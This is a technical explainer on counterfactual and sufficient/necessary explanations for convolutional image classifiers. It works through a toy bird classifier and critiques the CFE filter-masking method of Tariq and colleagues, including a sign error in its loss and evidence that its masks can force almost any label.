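# Counterfactual explanations for image classifiers by editing internal filter activations

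## Filters, activations and counterfactual explanations

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label, such as a species of bird, from a fixed list. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which learn millions of internal numbers from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a person, and they give no reason for their labels. A counterfactual explanation provides one kind of reason by identifying a small change that would have made the classifier return a different label. Most researchers look for that change in the picture, but some look for it in the network's filters, which are learned pattern detectors. They try to find which filters one would have to switch off, keep or strengthen to get another label.

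It is easy to check an edit of this kind by changing a few activation values, running the rest of the network and reading off the new label. It is harder to say what the edit shows about why the classifier labelled the original picture as it did, partly because researchers in this field use the words "contrastive" and "necessary" in conflicting senses.

### From image to label

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the layer's input. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and (in the usual design) replaces a negative total with zero. These totals form the filter's feature map, which has high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low or zero values elsewhere. The first layer works on pixels and each later layer works on the feature maps of the layer before it,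 so the patterns tend to progress from edges and spots of colour to parts such as beaks and wing bars. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, expect each unit of the last convolutional layer to respond to some visual pattern, and treat its feature map as a map of where that pattern is present. This is a working assumption. The network contains only weights, so a name such as "red eye" for a filter is a person's interpretation of the images that activate it.

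Many networks then apply global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all its positions to give one number per filter, the filter's activation. These numbers form the pooled activation vector, g. In VGG-16, a network that appears often in this literature, the last convolutional layer has 512 filters, so g has 512 entries. Averaging discards location, so g indicates how strongly a red patch registered over the whole image, but not whether it was on the wing or on a berry in the background.

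The classification head turns g into one score per class. In the simplest case the head is a single linear layer, and the score of class c is

z_c = Σ_k W(k,c) g(k) + b_c

where W(k,c) is the weight that links filter k to class c and b_c is a constant, the bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, since it had next to no effect on accuracy. A last step, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities:

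p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax keeps the classes in the same order but stretches the differences between their scores, so a lead of 4.5 points becomes odds of 90 to 1.

VGG-16 in its original form ends in several dense layers, which mix all their inputs nonlinearly. Zhou and colleagues removed them from their VGG network, added one convolutional layer, and finished with pooling and a single softmax layer. After retraining, the share of wrong first guesses on the ImageNet validation images was 33.4%, against 31.2% for the original. That is a small price for what it buys, because with a linear head the lead of one class over another splits into one term per filter:

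z_c − z_c′ = Σ_k [W(k,c) − W(k,c′)] g(k) + (b_c − b_c′)

This sum shows exactly how much each filter adds to the lead or takes away from it, which would not be possible with a head that has several nonlinear layers. *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers* (Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor, 2025) uses the simple kind of head in its test classifier. Its counterfactual explanation (CFE) model, a second network that picks out filters, takes g as its input.

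### A classifier small enough to solve by hand

The classifier in the table is a made-up example, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. It has four filters, three classes and no biases, and it has just processed a photograph of a blackbird.

| Filter | Activation g(k) | Weight for blackbird | Weight for cowbird | Weight for warbler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark body | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
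| Red eye | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Branches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Blackbird scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. Cowbird scores 1 × 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, and warbler scores 2 × 1 = 2. Softmax gives blackbird about 98.7%, cowbird 1.1% and warbler 0.2%, so the classifier predicts blackbird.

Blackbird leads cowbird by 4.5 points. The red patch adds 6 points to the lead and the red eye subtracts 1.5. The dark body supplies a quarter of blackbird's score but doesn't affect the lead, because it adds the same 2 points to cowbird. The branches filter is deliberately flawed. It responds to background and counts towards warbler, as it might if most of the warblers in the training photographs had been sitting in trees.

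### What a counterfactual explanation is

The standard definition of a counterfactual explanation comes from work on automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have received it with an income of £45,000. In general, the explanation lists some variables and their actual values, gives other values for them, and states that the outcome would have been different with those values and everything else unchanged. Many such statements are true of any one decision. Wachter and colleagues prefer the one that changes the values as little as possible as the ideal, and they call the situation it describes the "closest possible world", a phrase borrowed from philosophy.

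They turn this into a search. Training a classifier means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual one holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for an x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f(x′) is the classifier's output for x′, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises inputs far from x. The procedure raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′.

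The result depends heavily on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that variable normally varies in the data, because this measure favours solutions that change only a few variables. They also show that the search can return impossible counterfactuals. On records of American law students, in which race took only the values 0 and 1, it returned students with a race of 0.3 or −0.4, even though these points were close to the original and flipped the prediction as required.

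Images make this problem worse. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) shows the intended kind of result, in which a method redraws a handwritten 3 as an 8 so that a digit classifier labels it 8. But the same kind of search can produce an adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels that people hardly notice but that makes the classifier return an entirely different label. Wachter and colleagues called this "a counterfactual by a different name". They suspected that the altered images lie just outside the space of real ones, and thought that researchers would have to characterise that space better before anyone could rely on counterfactuals for natural images.

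### Changing pixels and changing activations

Researchers turned from pixels to filters partly because the space of possible pixel changes is "immense", as *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) puts it, so searching it takes a lot of computation and the results are hard to interpret. Tariq and colleagues add that changing the pixels shows how the output reacts but not the computation in between.

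The same definition applies to filter activations, with g in place of x and the classification head in place of f. An explanation is then a statement such as "if the red-eye filter's activation had been higher by a stated amount, and every other activation had stayed the same, the output would have been cowbird." A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, while g for VGG-16 contains 512, and the head takes little compute to run.

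Moving from external facts to activations changes what the explanation is for. Wachter and colleagues offered counterfactuals as a way to explain decisions without opening the black box. Their statements concern external facts such as income, which an applicant can understand, dispute or change. Activations are internal to the network and are mainly useful to someone who wants to inspect or repair it. The question of possible worlds also returns, because all the filters take their input from the same pixels, and there may be no image that would raise the red-eye activation and leave the other three unchanged. This matters for whether such edits are faithful, that is, whether they show what the classifier relies on.

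Goyal and colleagues take a middle course by editing the feature maps before pooling. They replace some cells with cells copied from the feature maps of a second image, which the network assigns to the target class. Each inserted value therefore comes from a real image, but the edited feature maps as a whole may not match any real image.

### Two meanings of "contrastive"

A contrastive explanation, in the usual sense, answers the question "Why P rather than Q?". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, calls P the "fact" and Q the "foil", terms taken from the philosopher Peter Lipton. Miller distinguishes the foil, an outcome that did not occur, from a counterfactual, which in the causal sense is a situation in which some cause did not occur. For a classifier, the target class is the foil and the edited input or edited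 g is the counterfactual.

Naming a foil makes the explanation shorter. If someone asks why a program labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", mentioning the six legs is enough. The answer can omit wings and eyes, though a full account of what makes something a beetle would need them. Similarly, an explanation of the toy classifier's choice between blackbird and cowbird can omit the dark body because it does not distinguish the two.

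"What is enough for blackbird?" is a different question, because it doesn't compare blackbird with any particular other class. Tariq and colleagues call answers to this question contrastive and reserve "counterfactual" for edits that lead to another class. They cite *Explanations based on the Missing* by Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), whose method gives explanations in two parts. A pertinent positive is something whose presence is minimally sufficient for the classification, and a pertinent negative is something whose absence is necessary for it. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills, probably has flu and not pneumonia. The cough, cold and fever are the positives, and the missing sputum and chills are the negatives. In one of the 2018 paper's digit examples, the negative is a short horizontal stroke that would make the network output 5 if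 it were added at the top of a 3.

Dhurandhar and colleagues use "contrastive explanation" for the two halves together. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative amounts to finding a counterfactual, which explains how Tariq and colleagues could call that half "counterfactual" and the other "contrastive". This naming is awkward because the half they call contrastive involves no contrast. Logicians use "contrastive" for the counterfactual half instead. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020), the features that guarantee a decision form an "abductive" explanation, and the features whose change would overturn it form a "contrastive" one. "Sufficient" is a safer word for what Tariq and colleagues call contrastive.

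### Sufficient and necessary sets of filters

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines both notions for pixels, and the definitions transfer directly to filters. Let S be some of the filters in a classifier that assigns an image to class c.

- S is sufficient if the output is still c when one keeps the activations in S and sets all the others to zero.
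- S is necessary if the output is no longer c when one sets the activations in S to zero and keeps all the others.

Either kind of set is minimal if no smaller set inside it passes the same test. The definitions describe the results of interventions. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that x can be causally necessary for y without y being causally sufficient for x, whereas in logic the first implies the second.

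A set of filters can be sufficient for a class without being necessary. If two filters both respond to red shoulders and either alone is enough to produce the label, then each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Tariq and colleagues describe their first goal as finding the filters "necessary" for the original class, but elsewhere call the same filters "minimally sufficient". The second description is correct, because their training objective rewards small sets that keep the class and has no term that tests whether the class would change without them.

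More surprisingly, a sufficient set can stop being sufficient when one adds to it. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that a standard network, ResNet50, labels "ladybug". A small group of its pixels, with the rest masked, also gets the label "ladybug", but with ten or twenty more pixels from the same photograph the label becomes "eft", a young newt. Linear heads behave this way too. Suppose three filters contribute 2, 2 and −3 points to the lead of the source class. The first alone keeps the class, with a lead of 2. The first and third together lose it, at −1, and all three restore it, at 1. The second filter is therefore necessary even though the first is sufficient without it, and the two sets share nothing. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proves that a sufficient and a necessary set must overlap if at least one of them keeps its property however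 many features one adds, a condition that fails in this example. (The theorem measures closeness of outputs and not the bare label, but the lesson is the same.)

Keeping the label is also a weak requirement, because the classifier's confidence can still fall sharply. Kelly and Chockler report an image of a washbasin that ResNet50 recognised with a confidence of 0.6. A sufficient set of the image's pixels kept the label, but with a confidence of 0.04.

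Both tests depend on the values that replace the removed filters' outputs. Zero is the natural choice for filters whose output is never negative, since it means the pattern is absent, but a filter that is always somewhat active on real photographs never takes that value. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* instead averages the classifier's output over a reference distribution of replacement values, and it calls a set necessary only if the output without it falls back to about the average for that distribution. Logicians define necessity more broadly still. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a necessary reason is a minimal set of features that will change the decision if someone alters them in the right way, and switching a filter off is only one way to alter it. In the toy classifier, setting the red-eye filter to zero widens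 blackbird's lead over cowbird from 4.5 to 6, so by the switching-off test the filter is not necessary for the label. But raising it cuts that lead by 3 points for every unit of activation, so a large enough increase would change the label.

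## The filters that are enough to keep a prediction

The CFE model, which Tariq and colleagues first published in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2022, consists of two small trained networks called explainers. One predicts the minimum incorrect (MI) filters, which would have to respond more strongly for the classifier to predict another class. The other predicts the minimum correct (MC) filters, a small set that is sufficient by itself for the class the classifier predicted. Each explainer returns its answer in one step, without a new search for each photograph.

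### How the explainer builds a mask

For the MC filters the procedure runs as follows.

1. The photograph passes through the classifier's convolutional layers and global average pooling, which produce g.
2. A dense layer with 512 outputs, one per filter, computes weighted sums of all the activations: a(k) = Σ_j V(k,j) g(j) + v(k).
3. A sigmoid function, s(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(k))), squeezes each sum into the range from 0 to 1.
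4. A threshold sets every s(k) below 0.5 to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The results form the mask, F.
5. The mask multiplies g entry by entry, so a filter with a mask value of zero drops out.
6. The classifier's own head classifies the masked vector.

Training changes only V and v, which total 262,656 parameters for VGG-16. The convolutional layers and the head stay frozen because the aim is to explain the existing classifier.

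The sigmoid equals 0.5 when a(k) is zero, so the explainer keeps filter k when a(k) is positive and drops it when a(k) is negative. The explainer is in effect 512 linear yes-or-no rules. A rule can depend on other filters, such as keeping the red-patch filter only if the branches filter has low activation. But a linear rule can't express a condition such as "keep this filter if exactly one of those two is active".

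During training, a surviving mask entry can have any value from 0.5 to 1. A strictly binary mask would block learning, because training follows the slope of the loss and a function that jumps from 0 to 1 is flat everywhere except at the jump. Tariq and colleagues write that the mask gets close to binary as training progresses, and they round it only at inference, when the finished explainer is in use. Without the rounding, the mask would also rescale the activations it keeps. In the toy classifier, a mask value of 0.5 on the red patch would halve its activation, and blackbird would get 91% from that filter alone instead of 99.5%. *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)* (Khan, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) uses the same layer and threshold and turns the edited activations into pictures.

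The threshold has a side effect that neither paper discusses. The mask is also flat below 0.5, so when the explainer drops a filter for an image, that image provides no gradient to the filter's row of weights. If the explainer drops the filter for every training image, those weights stop changing and the explainer can't start using the filter again. The filters that the explainer keeps may therefore depend partly on its random initial weights.

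### Three losses, and a sign error

Training minimises a sum of three losses. The cross-entropy loss is high when the masked vector gives the wanted class c a low probability p_c. For one image it is −ln p_c, which is 0.01 at a probability of 99% and 0.69 at 50%. The sparsity loss is the L1 norm of the mask, meaning the sum of its entries, and a weight λ sets how much it counts. The logits loss rewards a high score for class c before softmax ("logit" is another word for that score). With the signs that Tariq and colleagues must have intended, the total for one image is

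L = −ln p_c + λ Σ_k F(k) − Σ_k F(k) g(k) W(k,c)

where W(k,c) is again the weight in the head that links filter k to class c.

As printed, however, the objective penalises a high score for the class. Equation 3 of the paper subtracts the logits loss, but equation 6 already defines that loss as a negative sum, so the two minus signs cancel. In the toy classifier with λ = 1, a mask that keeps only the red patch would have a loss of about 7 (0.005 + 1 + 6), while a mask that keeps nothing would have a loss of 1.1. The explainer would therefore learn to switch off every filter.

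The minus sign was almost certainly meant to favour filters with a higher weight for the desired class, as the accompanying text explains. On training images, the logits loss was −0.313 for an explainer trained with it and −0.275 for one trained without it. Training with the loss made it more negative, as expected if the program added it to the total, so the error is probably in the write-up and not in the experiments. The same error appears in a follow-up by Tariq and Zia (2025), *Leveraging counterfactual concepts for debugging and improving CNN model performance*, in the term meant to encourage a class's MC filters during retraining. Equation 6 also puts each product between norm bars. Read as absolute values, these would reward a filter that counts heavily against the class as much as one that counts for it, so a plain signed sum seems to have been intended.

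Once the signs are right, one can combine the sparsity and logits losses into a single sum:

Σ_k F(k) [λ − g(k) W(k,c)]

If we ignore cross-entropy, the best mask keeps a filter if the filter contributes more than λ to the class's score. In the toy classifier, the red patch contributes 6 points to blackbird and the dark body contributes 2, so the best mask for λ = 3 keeps only the red patch. Blackbird then scores 6 and the other classes score 0, which gives blackbird a probability of 99.5%. This is slightly higher than the full classifier's 98.7% because the mask also removes the evidence for cowbird and warbler.

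With λ = 1, the best mask also keeps the dark-body filter, even though that filter adds as much to the cowbird score as to the blackbird score. The logits loss rewards evidence for a class whether or not other classes share it. Filter 147 in the bird experiments may be an example. The explainer kept it for nearly all the test photographs of red-winged blackbirds, and it is also among the leading MC filters for a photograph of a bronzed cowbird, where Tariq and colleagues associate it with the bird's head and beak.

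### Tests on photographs of birds

The experiments use the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) 2011 dataset, which contains photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with 5,794 images for testing. The classifier is a VGG-16 with dropout and a new linear output layer. (Dropout sets a random share of the activations, here half, to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them.) Tariq and colleagues started from weights learned on ImageNet, trained the output layer for 50 passes through the data, and fine-tuned the whole network for another 150. The classifier labelled 99.0% of the training images correctly but only 69.5% of the test images. They trained the explainer for 200 passes, with λ = 2 for the MC filters.

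The main example is a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, which the full classifier recognises with a probability of 99.9%. The explainer kept 13 of the 512 filters (2.5%), and with those alone the probability for this photograph was still 99.8%. Two of the most active filters respond to the area around the red spot on the wing, and another responds to the belly.

Tariq and colleagues also varied λ for the explainer trained towards "Red-winged blackbird". The table gives their results on test images. Its second column is the share of images that the masked classifier assigned to that class.

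| λ | Assigned to "Red-winged blackbird" | Cross-entropy | Average number of filters kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.341 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 0.568 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 98.1% | 0.973 | 11.4 |

A heavier penalty halves the number of filters and hardly affects the label, but it greatly reduces the classifier's confidence in that label. If the reported cross-entropy is the average of −ln p_c, the geometric mean of p_c falls from 71% to 57% to 38%. On training images, the explainer kept slightly fewer filters (20.5, 14.5 and 10.1), and the cross-entropy was lower at all three penalty settings.

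These values of λ don't carry over to another implementation, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to find a suitable λ by trial. For λ = 2 the reported sparsity loss on test images is 0.449, but 16 mask entries of at least 0.5 each must sum to at least 8. The reported loss is close to 0.03 per filter in every run, so the program seems to have divided the sum by a constant that the equation omits.

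They tested the logits loss by removing it, with λ fixed at 2. On test images, the average number of filters fell from 16.0 to 14.9, cross-entropy rose from 0.568 to 0.678, and the share of images with the wanted label rose from 99.1% to 99.2%. They conclude that without this loss the explainer picks filters that matter less to the class. But the logits loss may simply make the explainer keep more filters. Linear interpolation between the results for λ = 2 and λ = 4 gives a cross-entropy of about 0.66 at 14.9 filters with the logits loss in place, only slightly better than the 0.678 without it. Raising λ slightly would therefore have had nearly the same effect as removing the loss. The comparison covers one class and apparently one training run, so it is weak evidence that the logits loss finds better filters.

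### One trained network or a search for each image

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) calls methods of this general kind "amortized" because the computation for one round of training is spread over all later explanations. Methods that perturb an image and observe the output need a separate run of the network for every perturbation. The popular methods LIME and SHAP try many subsets of features for each input, whereas a trained selector needs one forward pass.

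That is a large saving when a method works on pixels, but a much smaller one here, because the convolutional layers, which do most of the computation, have to run only once per photograph. Trying a mask then takes only about 100,000 multiplications (512 filters times 200 classes). For a linear head, finding the fewest filters that keep the wanted class ahead of each of the 199 others is an integer linear programme with 512 yes-or-no variables, and general-purpose solvers exist for such problems. Tariq and colleagues criticise exhaustive search over image regions as slow, but they don't compare their explainer with a search over pooled activations. That comparison would show whether training the explainer is worthwhile.

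A trained explainer also makes it easy to compile statistics for a class, because it applies the same rules to every image. For the 30 red-winged blackbird images in the test set, the explainer used only 31 different filters in total, and filters 44, 147 and 364 appeared in nearly every mask. Tariq and Zia build on this regularity by pooling the MC filters of training images that the classifier labels correctly and confidently, and treating the pooled set as the normal pattern for the class.

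The method needs a separate explainer for each class. The training procedure takes a class as input and runs through the whole training set with that class as the target. The printed algorithm obscures this because it also uses the target's symbol, c, for the class predicted for each image, but the description of the experiments refers to explainers trained for a given class. Covering all the CUB labels would take 200 dense layers, each trained for 200 passes, with about 52 million weights in total. These weights are no easier to interpret than the classifier's, and the explainer outputs a list of filters without any reason for their selection.

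Training also doesn't ensure that the list is as short as possible, despite the word "minimum". The L1 norm adds up mask values instead of counting filters, and training balances that sum against the two other losses. Many of the sets found with λ = 2 were larger than necessary, because they average 16.0 filters, while the results for a different λ show that an average of 11.4 is enough to keep the label for 98.1% of the images. The explainer also uses one set of linear rules for all images, so it can't tailor the mask to a single image as a search could.

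Testing whether an individual answer is minimal would take very little compute. A set of 13 filters has 8,192 subsets, and running the head on each would show whether a smaller subset also keeps the class. The test would have to try them all, rather than just remove one filter at a time, because adding a filter to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, and adding another can make it sufficient again. A set that passed would be minimal in Kelly and Chockler's sense, though a smaller set that includes other filters might also keep the class. Tariq and colleagues don't report running this test.

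### When the mask chooses the class

A more serious problem would remain even if the sets were truly minimal. Suppose we keep one filter of the toy classifier and set the other three to zero, without changing the photograph of the blackbird.

| Only filter kept | Blackbird | Cowbird | Warbler | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | Blackbird |
| Dark body | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% | Tie |
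| Red eye | 15.4% | 69.1% | 15.4% | Cowbird |
| Branches | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% | Warbler |

The red patch is a sufficient set for blackbird, but the red eye alone gives cowbird and the branches alone give warbler, so the choice of mask can determine the label. Getting these labels didn't require increasing any activation, only removing the evidence for the competing classes.

The same holds for any linear head without biases. If a filter is active at all, and class c gives it a larger weight than every other class does, then that filter alone will produce c. The strength of its response affects the probability but not the label, because the label depends only on which class scores highest, not on how g compares with the activations from a real photograph of class c. An activation of 0.5 for the red eye may be much weaker than an actual cowbird would produce, but it still determines the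 label because the mask leaves no other activation to outweigh it.

The results on CUB suggest that this happens on a large scale. Tariq and colleagues describe the filter counts in their λ experiment as those needed to classify "all train or test images in the CUB dataset" as red-winged blackbirds. Taken literally, the 99.1% at λ = 2 means that the explainer found a mask with the desired effect for about 5,740 of the 5,794 test images, although only 30 of the test images show the species. The arithmetic supports this reading, because a figure covering just those 30 images would be 100% with no failures and at most 96.7% otherwise.

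The explainer can make the classifier label almost any bird in the dataset a red-winged blackbird just by deleting filters. An MC explanation relies on the classifier still predicting the class when only the chosen filters remain. Nearly every image passes that test for this class, including images the classifier had assigned to another bird. Passing is therefore poor evidence that the kept filters were the reason for the original prediction. They may be filters that the head weights heavily for that class, which could be identified from the weights without looking at the image.

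The probability under the mask is more informative than the label. With the mask applied, the classifier gave the featured blackbird's class a probability of 99.8%, compared with a typical value of about 57% over all test images, so the masks seem to preserve much stronger evidence when the bird really is a red-winged blackbird. It is unclear how reliable this difference is, because Tariq and colleagues give the 99.8% figure for only one photograph. A fairer test would apply each class's explainer to images that the classifier assigned to that class and to images that it did not, and compare the probabilities.

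Jethani and colleagues found a related failure in pixel-selecting explainers that train two networks together: a selector, which chooses some pixels of an image, and a predictor, which predicts the class from those pixels. The selector is meant to learn to find the informative pixels, but it can also classify the image and encode the class in its choice of pixels. With ten digits, for example, it could select one particular pixel for every 0, another for every 1, and so on, and the predictor would learn the code without needing the pixel values. Jethani and colleagues prove that the networks select at most one pixel at the optimum if the image determines the class, there are at least as many pixels as classes, and the training penalty grows with the number of pixels selected.

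One of these methods, L2X, came close to this in practice. On handwritten digits, it reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. To test how much the selected pixels reveal by themselves, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images with randomly chosen pixels hidden. Because the hiding was random, EVAL-X had no code to learn. Given L2X's single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, little better than guessing among ten digits. Jethani and colleagues also built their own selector, REAL-X, whose predictor also learns from random selections. REAL-X's selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

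The pattern was similar on chest X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy dropped from 75.0% to 54.0% under the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 of the X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08 and L2X's was 3.57, where 1 is the best.

The proof doesn't apply to the CFE model, because its predictor is the frozen head of the original classifier and can't learn a private code. No such code is needed, since the head's weights already tie particular filters to particular classes, and keeping the right filters is enough to convey the class. The activation values matter more than they did for L2X, because a filter with an activation of zero contributes nothing, but the choice of filters can still largely determine the prediction.

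Jethani and colleagues raise a different objection to explainers that keep the original predictor, which is that masked inputs come from a different distribution than its training inputs. The classifier on CUB has some protection because its head was trained with dropout, on vectors in which about half of the activations were zero, but a vector with 499 zeros out of 512 is still far from those.

Their evaluator would be easy to adapt to filters. One would train a second head to predict the true class from the same pooled vectors, with random filters removed each time. The training would include very sparse vectors, to cover masks of the size the explainer produces. With enough capacity, this head could learn that a weak red-eye response is common in photographs of other birds, and it would no longer predict "cowbird" just because every other filter was inactive. If the MC filters still led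 this head to predict the right class, they would carry evidence from the photograph itself.

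## The filters that must be raised to reach another class

The CFE model's MI explainer starts from the same pooled vector g as the MC explainer, but it adds activation instead of removing it. For each photograph, it outputs the amount to add to each of the 512 filters, and the MI filters are those with an amount above zero.

### How the explainer sets the amounts

As in the MC explainer, a dense layer computes a weighted sum of all the activations, a(k), for each filter. A ReLU function then replaces negative sums with zero:

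F(k) = max(0, a(k))

The classifier's frozen head classifies g + F. Because an amount can have any size, Tariq and colleagues use no sigmoid or threshold here. The amount can't be negative, however, so the explainer can raise a filter or leave it alone, but not lower it.

The training loss for one image has two terms:

L = −ln p_t + λ Σ_k F(k)

Here p_t is the probability of the target class after the edit, and λ is 1. Tariq and colleagues drop the logits loss because they consider these two terms sufficient, and the algebra supports this. The MC penalty is roughly proportional to the number of filters, while this one is proportional to the total added activation. Raising filters that strongly favour the target class therefore increases p_t with the smallest penalty, so the loss needs no extra term to encourage it.

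Each explainer learns to move every training image to its one target class, so the source class doesn't appear in the loss. Because p_t depends on the scores of all 200 classes, the edit has to put the target ahead of the other 199, not just the class the classifier chose.

The main example is again the photograph of a red-winged blackbird, with the bronzed cowbird, the classifier's third choice, as the target. After the MI explainer's additions, the head gives "Bronzed cowbird" 99.9%. Tariq and colleagues show three of the raised filters. Filter 15 responds most to the cowbird's red eye, filter 158 to the bluish tinge on its wings, and filter 297 to its black neck. They take this to mean that the classifier would have been more likely to predict "cowbird" if the picture had shown the red eye and the blue tinge. The black neck is puzzling because, as they point out, both birds have one.

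The paper gives little evidence for the MI half of its method. All its measurements of filter sets (how many filters they contain, how often they produce the intended label, and what happens without them) concern MC filters. For MI filters, it shows a few worked examples on photographs but reports no success rate and no average number or size of the additions.

### The smallest edit when the head is linear

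Tariq and colleagues don't work out how small an MI edit could be. The derivation below is not theirs, and it relies only on their test classifier having a linear head.

Suppose first that only the source class s and the target class t matter. Let G = z_s − z_t be the lead of the source class, and let D(k) = W(k,t) − W(k,s) be the number of points that the target gains on the source for each unit added to filter k. The target draws level when

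Σ_k D(k) F(k) = G

No filter gains more than D_max, the largest of the D(k), for each unit added. The total addition must therefore be at least G / D_max, and the only way to get by with that little is to put all of it on the filter with the largest D(k). (If D_max is zero or negative, no addition works.) The smallest edit thus raises one filter, the one for which W(k,t) − W(k,s) is largest, by

G / [W(k,t) − W(k,s)]

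In the toy classifier, blackbird scores 4.5 points more than cowbird. The differences D(k) are −2 for the red patch, 0 for the dark body, 3 for the red eye and 0 for the branches. The smallest edit raises the red-eye filter by 4.5 / 3 = 1.5, which brings both classes to 8 points.

The edit changes a single filter because its size is measured by the L1 norm. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves that, for linear models, the best direction is the change of size one that moves the score furthest. Under the L1 norm this is a change to one variable, while under Euclidean distance it is a change to all variables in proportion to their weights. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives a formula for the Euclidean change. If reductions are allowed, the Euclidean edit of the toy classifier would raise the red eye by 1.04 and lower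 the red patch by 0.69. Changing only the measure of distance therefore gives a different explanation for the same classifier and photograph.

Awkwardly, the closest edit towards "cowbird" also raises the red-eye filter for every photograph that this classifier labels "blackbird", whether the bird's eye is visible, hidden or missing from the frame. This is because the choice of filter depends on D(k), which comes from the weights alone. The photograph affects only G, and therefore only the size of the edit. One could list the filter for every pair of classes from the weight table, without any photographs.

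Dividing each filter's change by its normal variation, as Wachter and colleagues suggest for the variables in a loan decision, would change which filter is chosen, but the choice would still be the same for every photograph. The chosen filter would be the one with the largest product of D(k) and normal variation. The scaling would still be an improvement, because the plain L1 norm counts one unit of activation as equally large for a filter that usually varies by 0.1 and one that varies by 10.

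### When other classes get in the way

A real classifier has many classes, and an addition that helps the target against one rival may help another even more. Suppose the toy classifier had a fourth class, the red-eyed vireo, with a weight of 5 for the red eye and 0 for everything else. Raising the red eye by 1.5 would still bring cowbird level with blackbird at 8 points, but it would take the vireo from 2.5 to 10. For cowbird to draw level with the vireo too, the edit must also raise the dark body by 2, which puts blackbird, cowbird and vireo at 10 points each.

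In general, one has to minimise Σ_k F(k) subject to

Σ_k [W(k,t) − W(k,c)] F(k) ≥ z_c − z_t for every class c other than t

with no F(k) below zero. This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly. Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, derive the same programme for softmax classifiers in general, with one inequality per rival class and with reductions allowed. For the CUB classifier it has 512 unknowns and 199 inequalities. A tie isn't yet a change of label, so they add a tiny margin to each inequality, though they found that their programs usually worked without it.

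The dark-body filter does not help separate cowbird from blackbird, but the smallest edit must raise it to keep the classifier from choosing a third class, the vireo. Filter 297, the black-neck filter, may be among the MI filters for the same reason. If so, it would be misleading to read the MI filters as the features that separate the two birds, because some of them may be there to rule out a species that does not appear in the explanation.

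When there are several rivals, the photograph affects which filters the edit raises, because it determines which rivals are close enough to matter. But its influence is limited, because it enters the programme only through the gaps z_c − z_t. A smallest edit also never needs more filters than there are rivals tied with the target after the edit. Tariq and colleagues report 13 MI filters for another photograph, of a blackbird that the classifier mistook for a warbler. Unless a dozen other species were close behind, their explainer probably raised more filters than it had to.

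### What a trained explainer adds

The amount in the two-class solution is a linear function of the activations, because G is linear too. A dense layer followed by ReLU can therefore reproduce the solution exactly. In the toy classifier, the row of weights for the red eye would be 2/3 for the red patch, −1 for the red eye and 0 for the other two filters, which are the head's own weights divided by 3. This row gives 2/3 × 3 − 0.5 = 1.5 for the blackbird photograph, and ReLU gives zero for any photograph in which cowbird already leads. An ideally trained explainer would take 200 passes through the data to learn weights that one could copy from the classifier.

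When there are many rival classes, the explainer can't match the exact solution. The amount a filter needs depends on which rival is hardest to outscore, and a single linear rule can't switch between rivals for each image. The rule is therefore a compromise, and it may add too much to most images in order to add enough to the difficult ones.

Speed isn't a strong reason to train an explainer either. *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (2023) develops very fast exact methods for softmax classifiers under squared Euclidean distance, intended for interactive use and for devices as small as mobile phones. An explainer could also be worthwhile if it learned which activations occur together in real photographs and so proposed only realistic combinations, but the MI loss has no term that would train it to do this.

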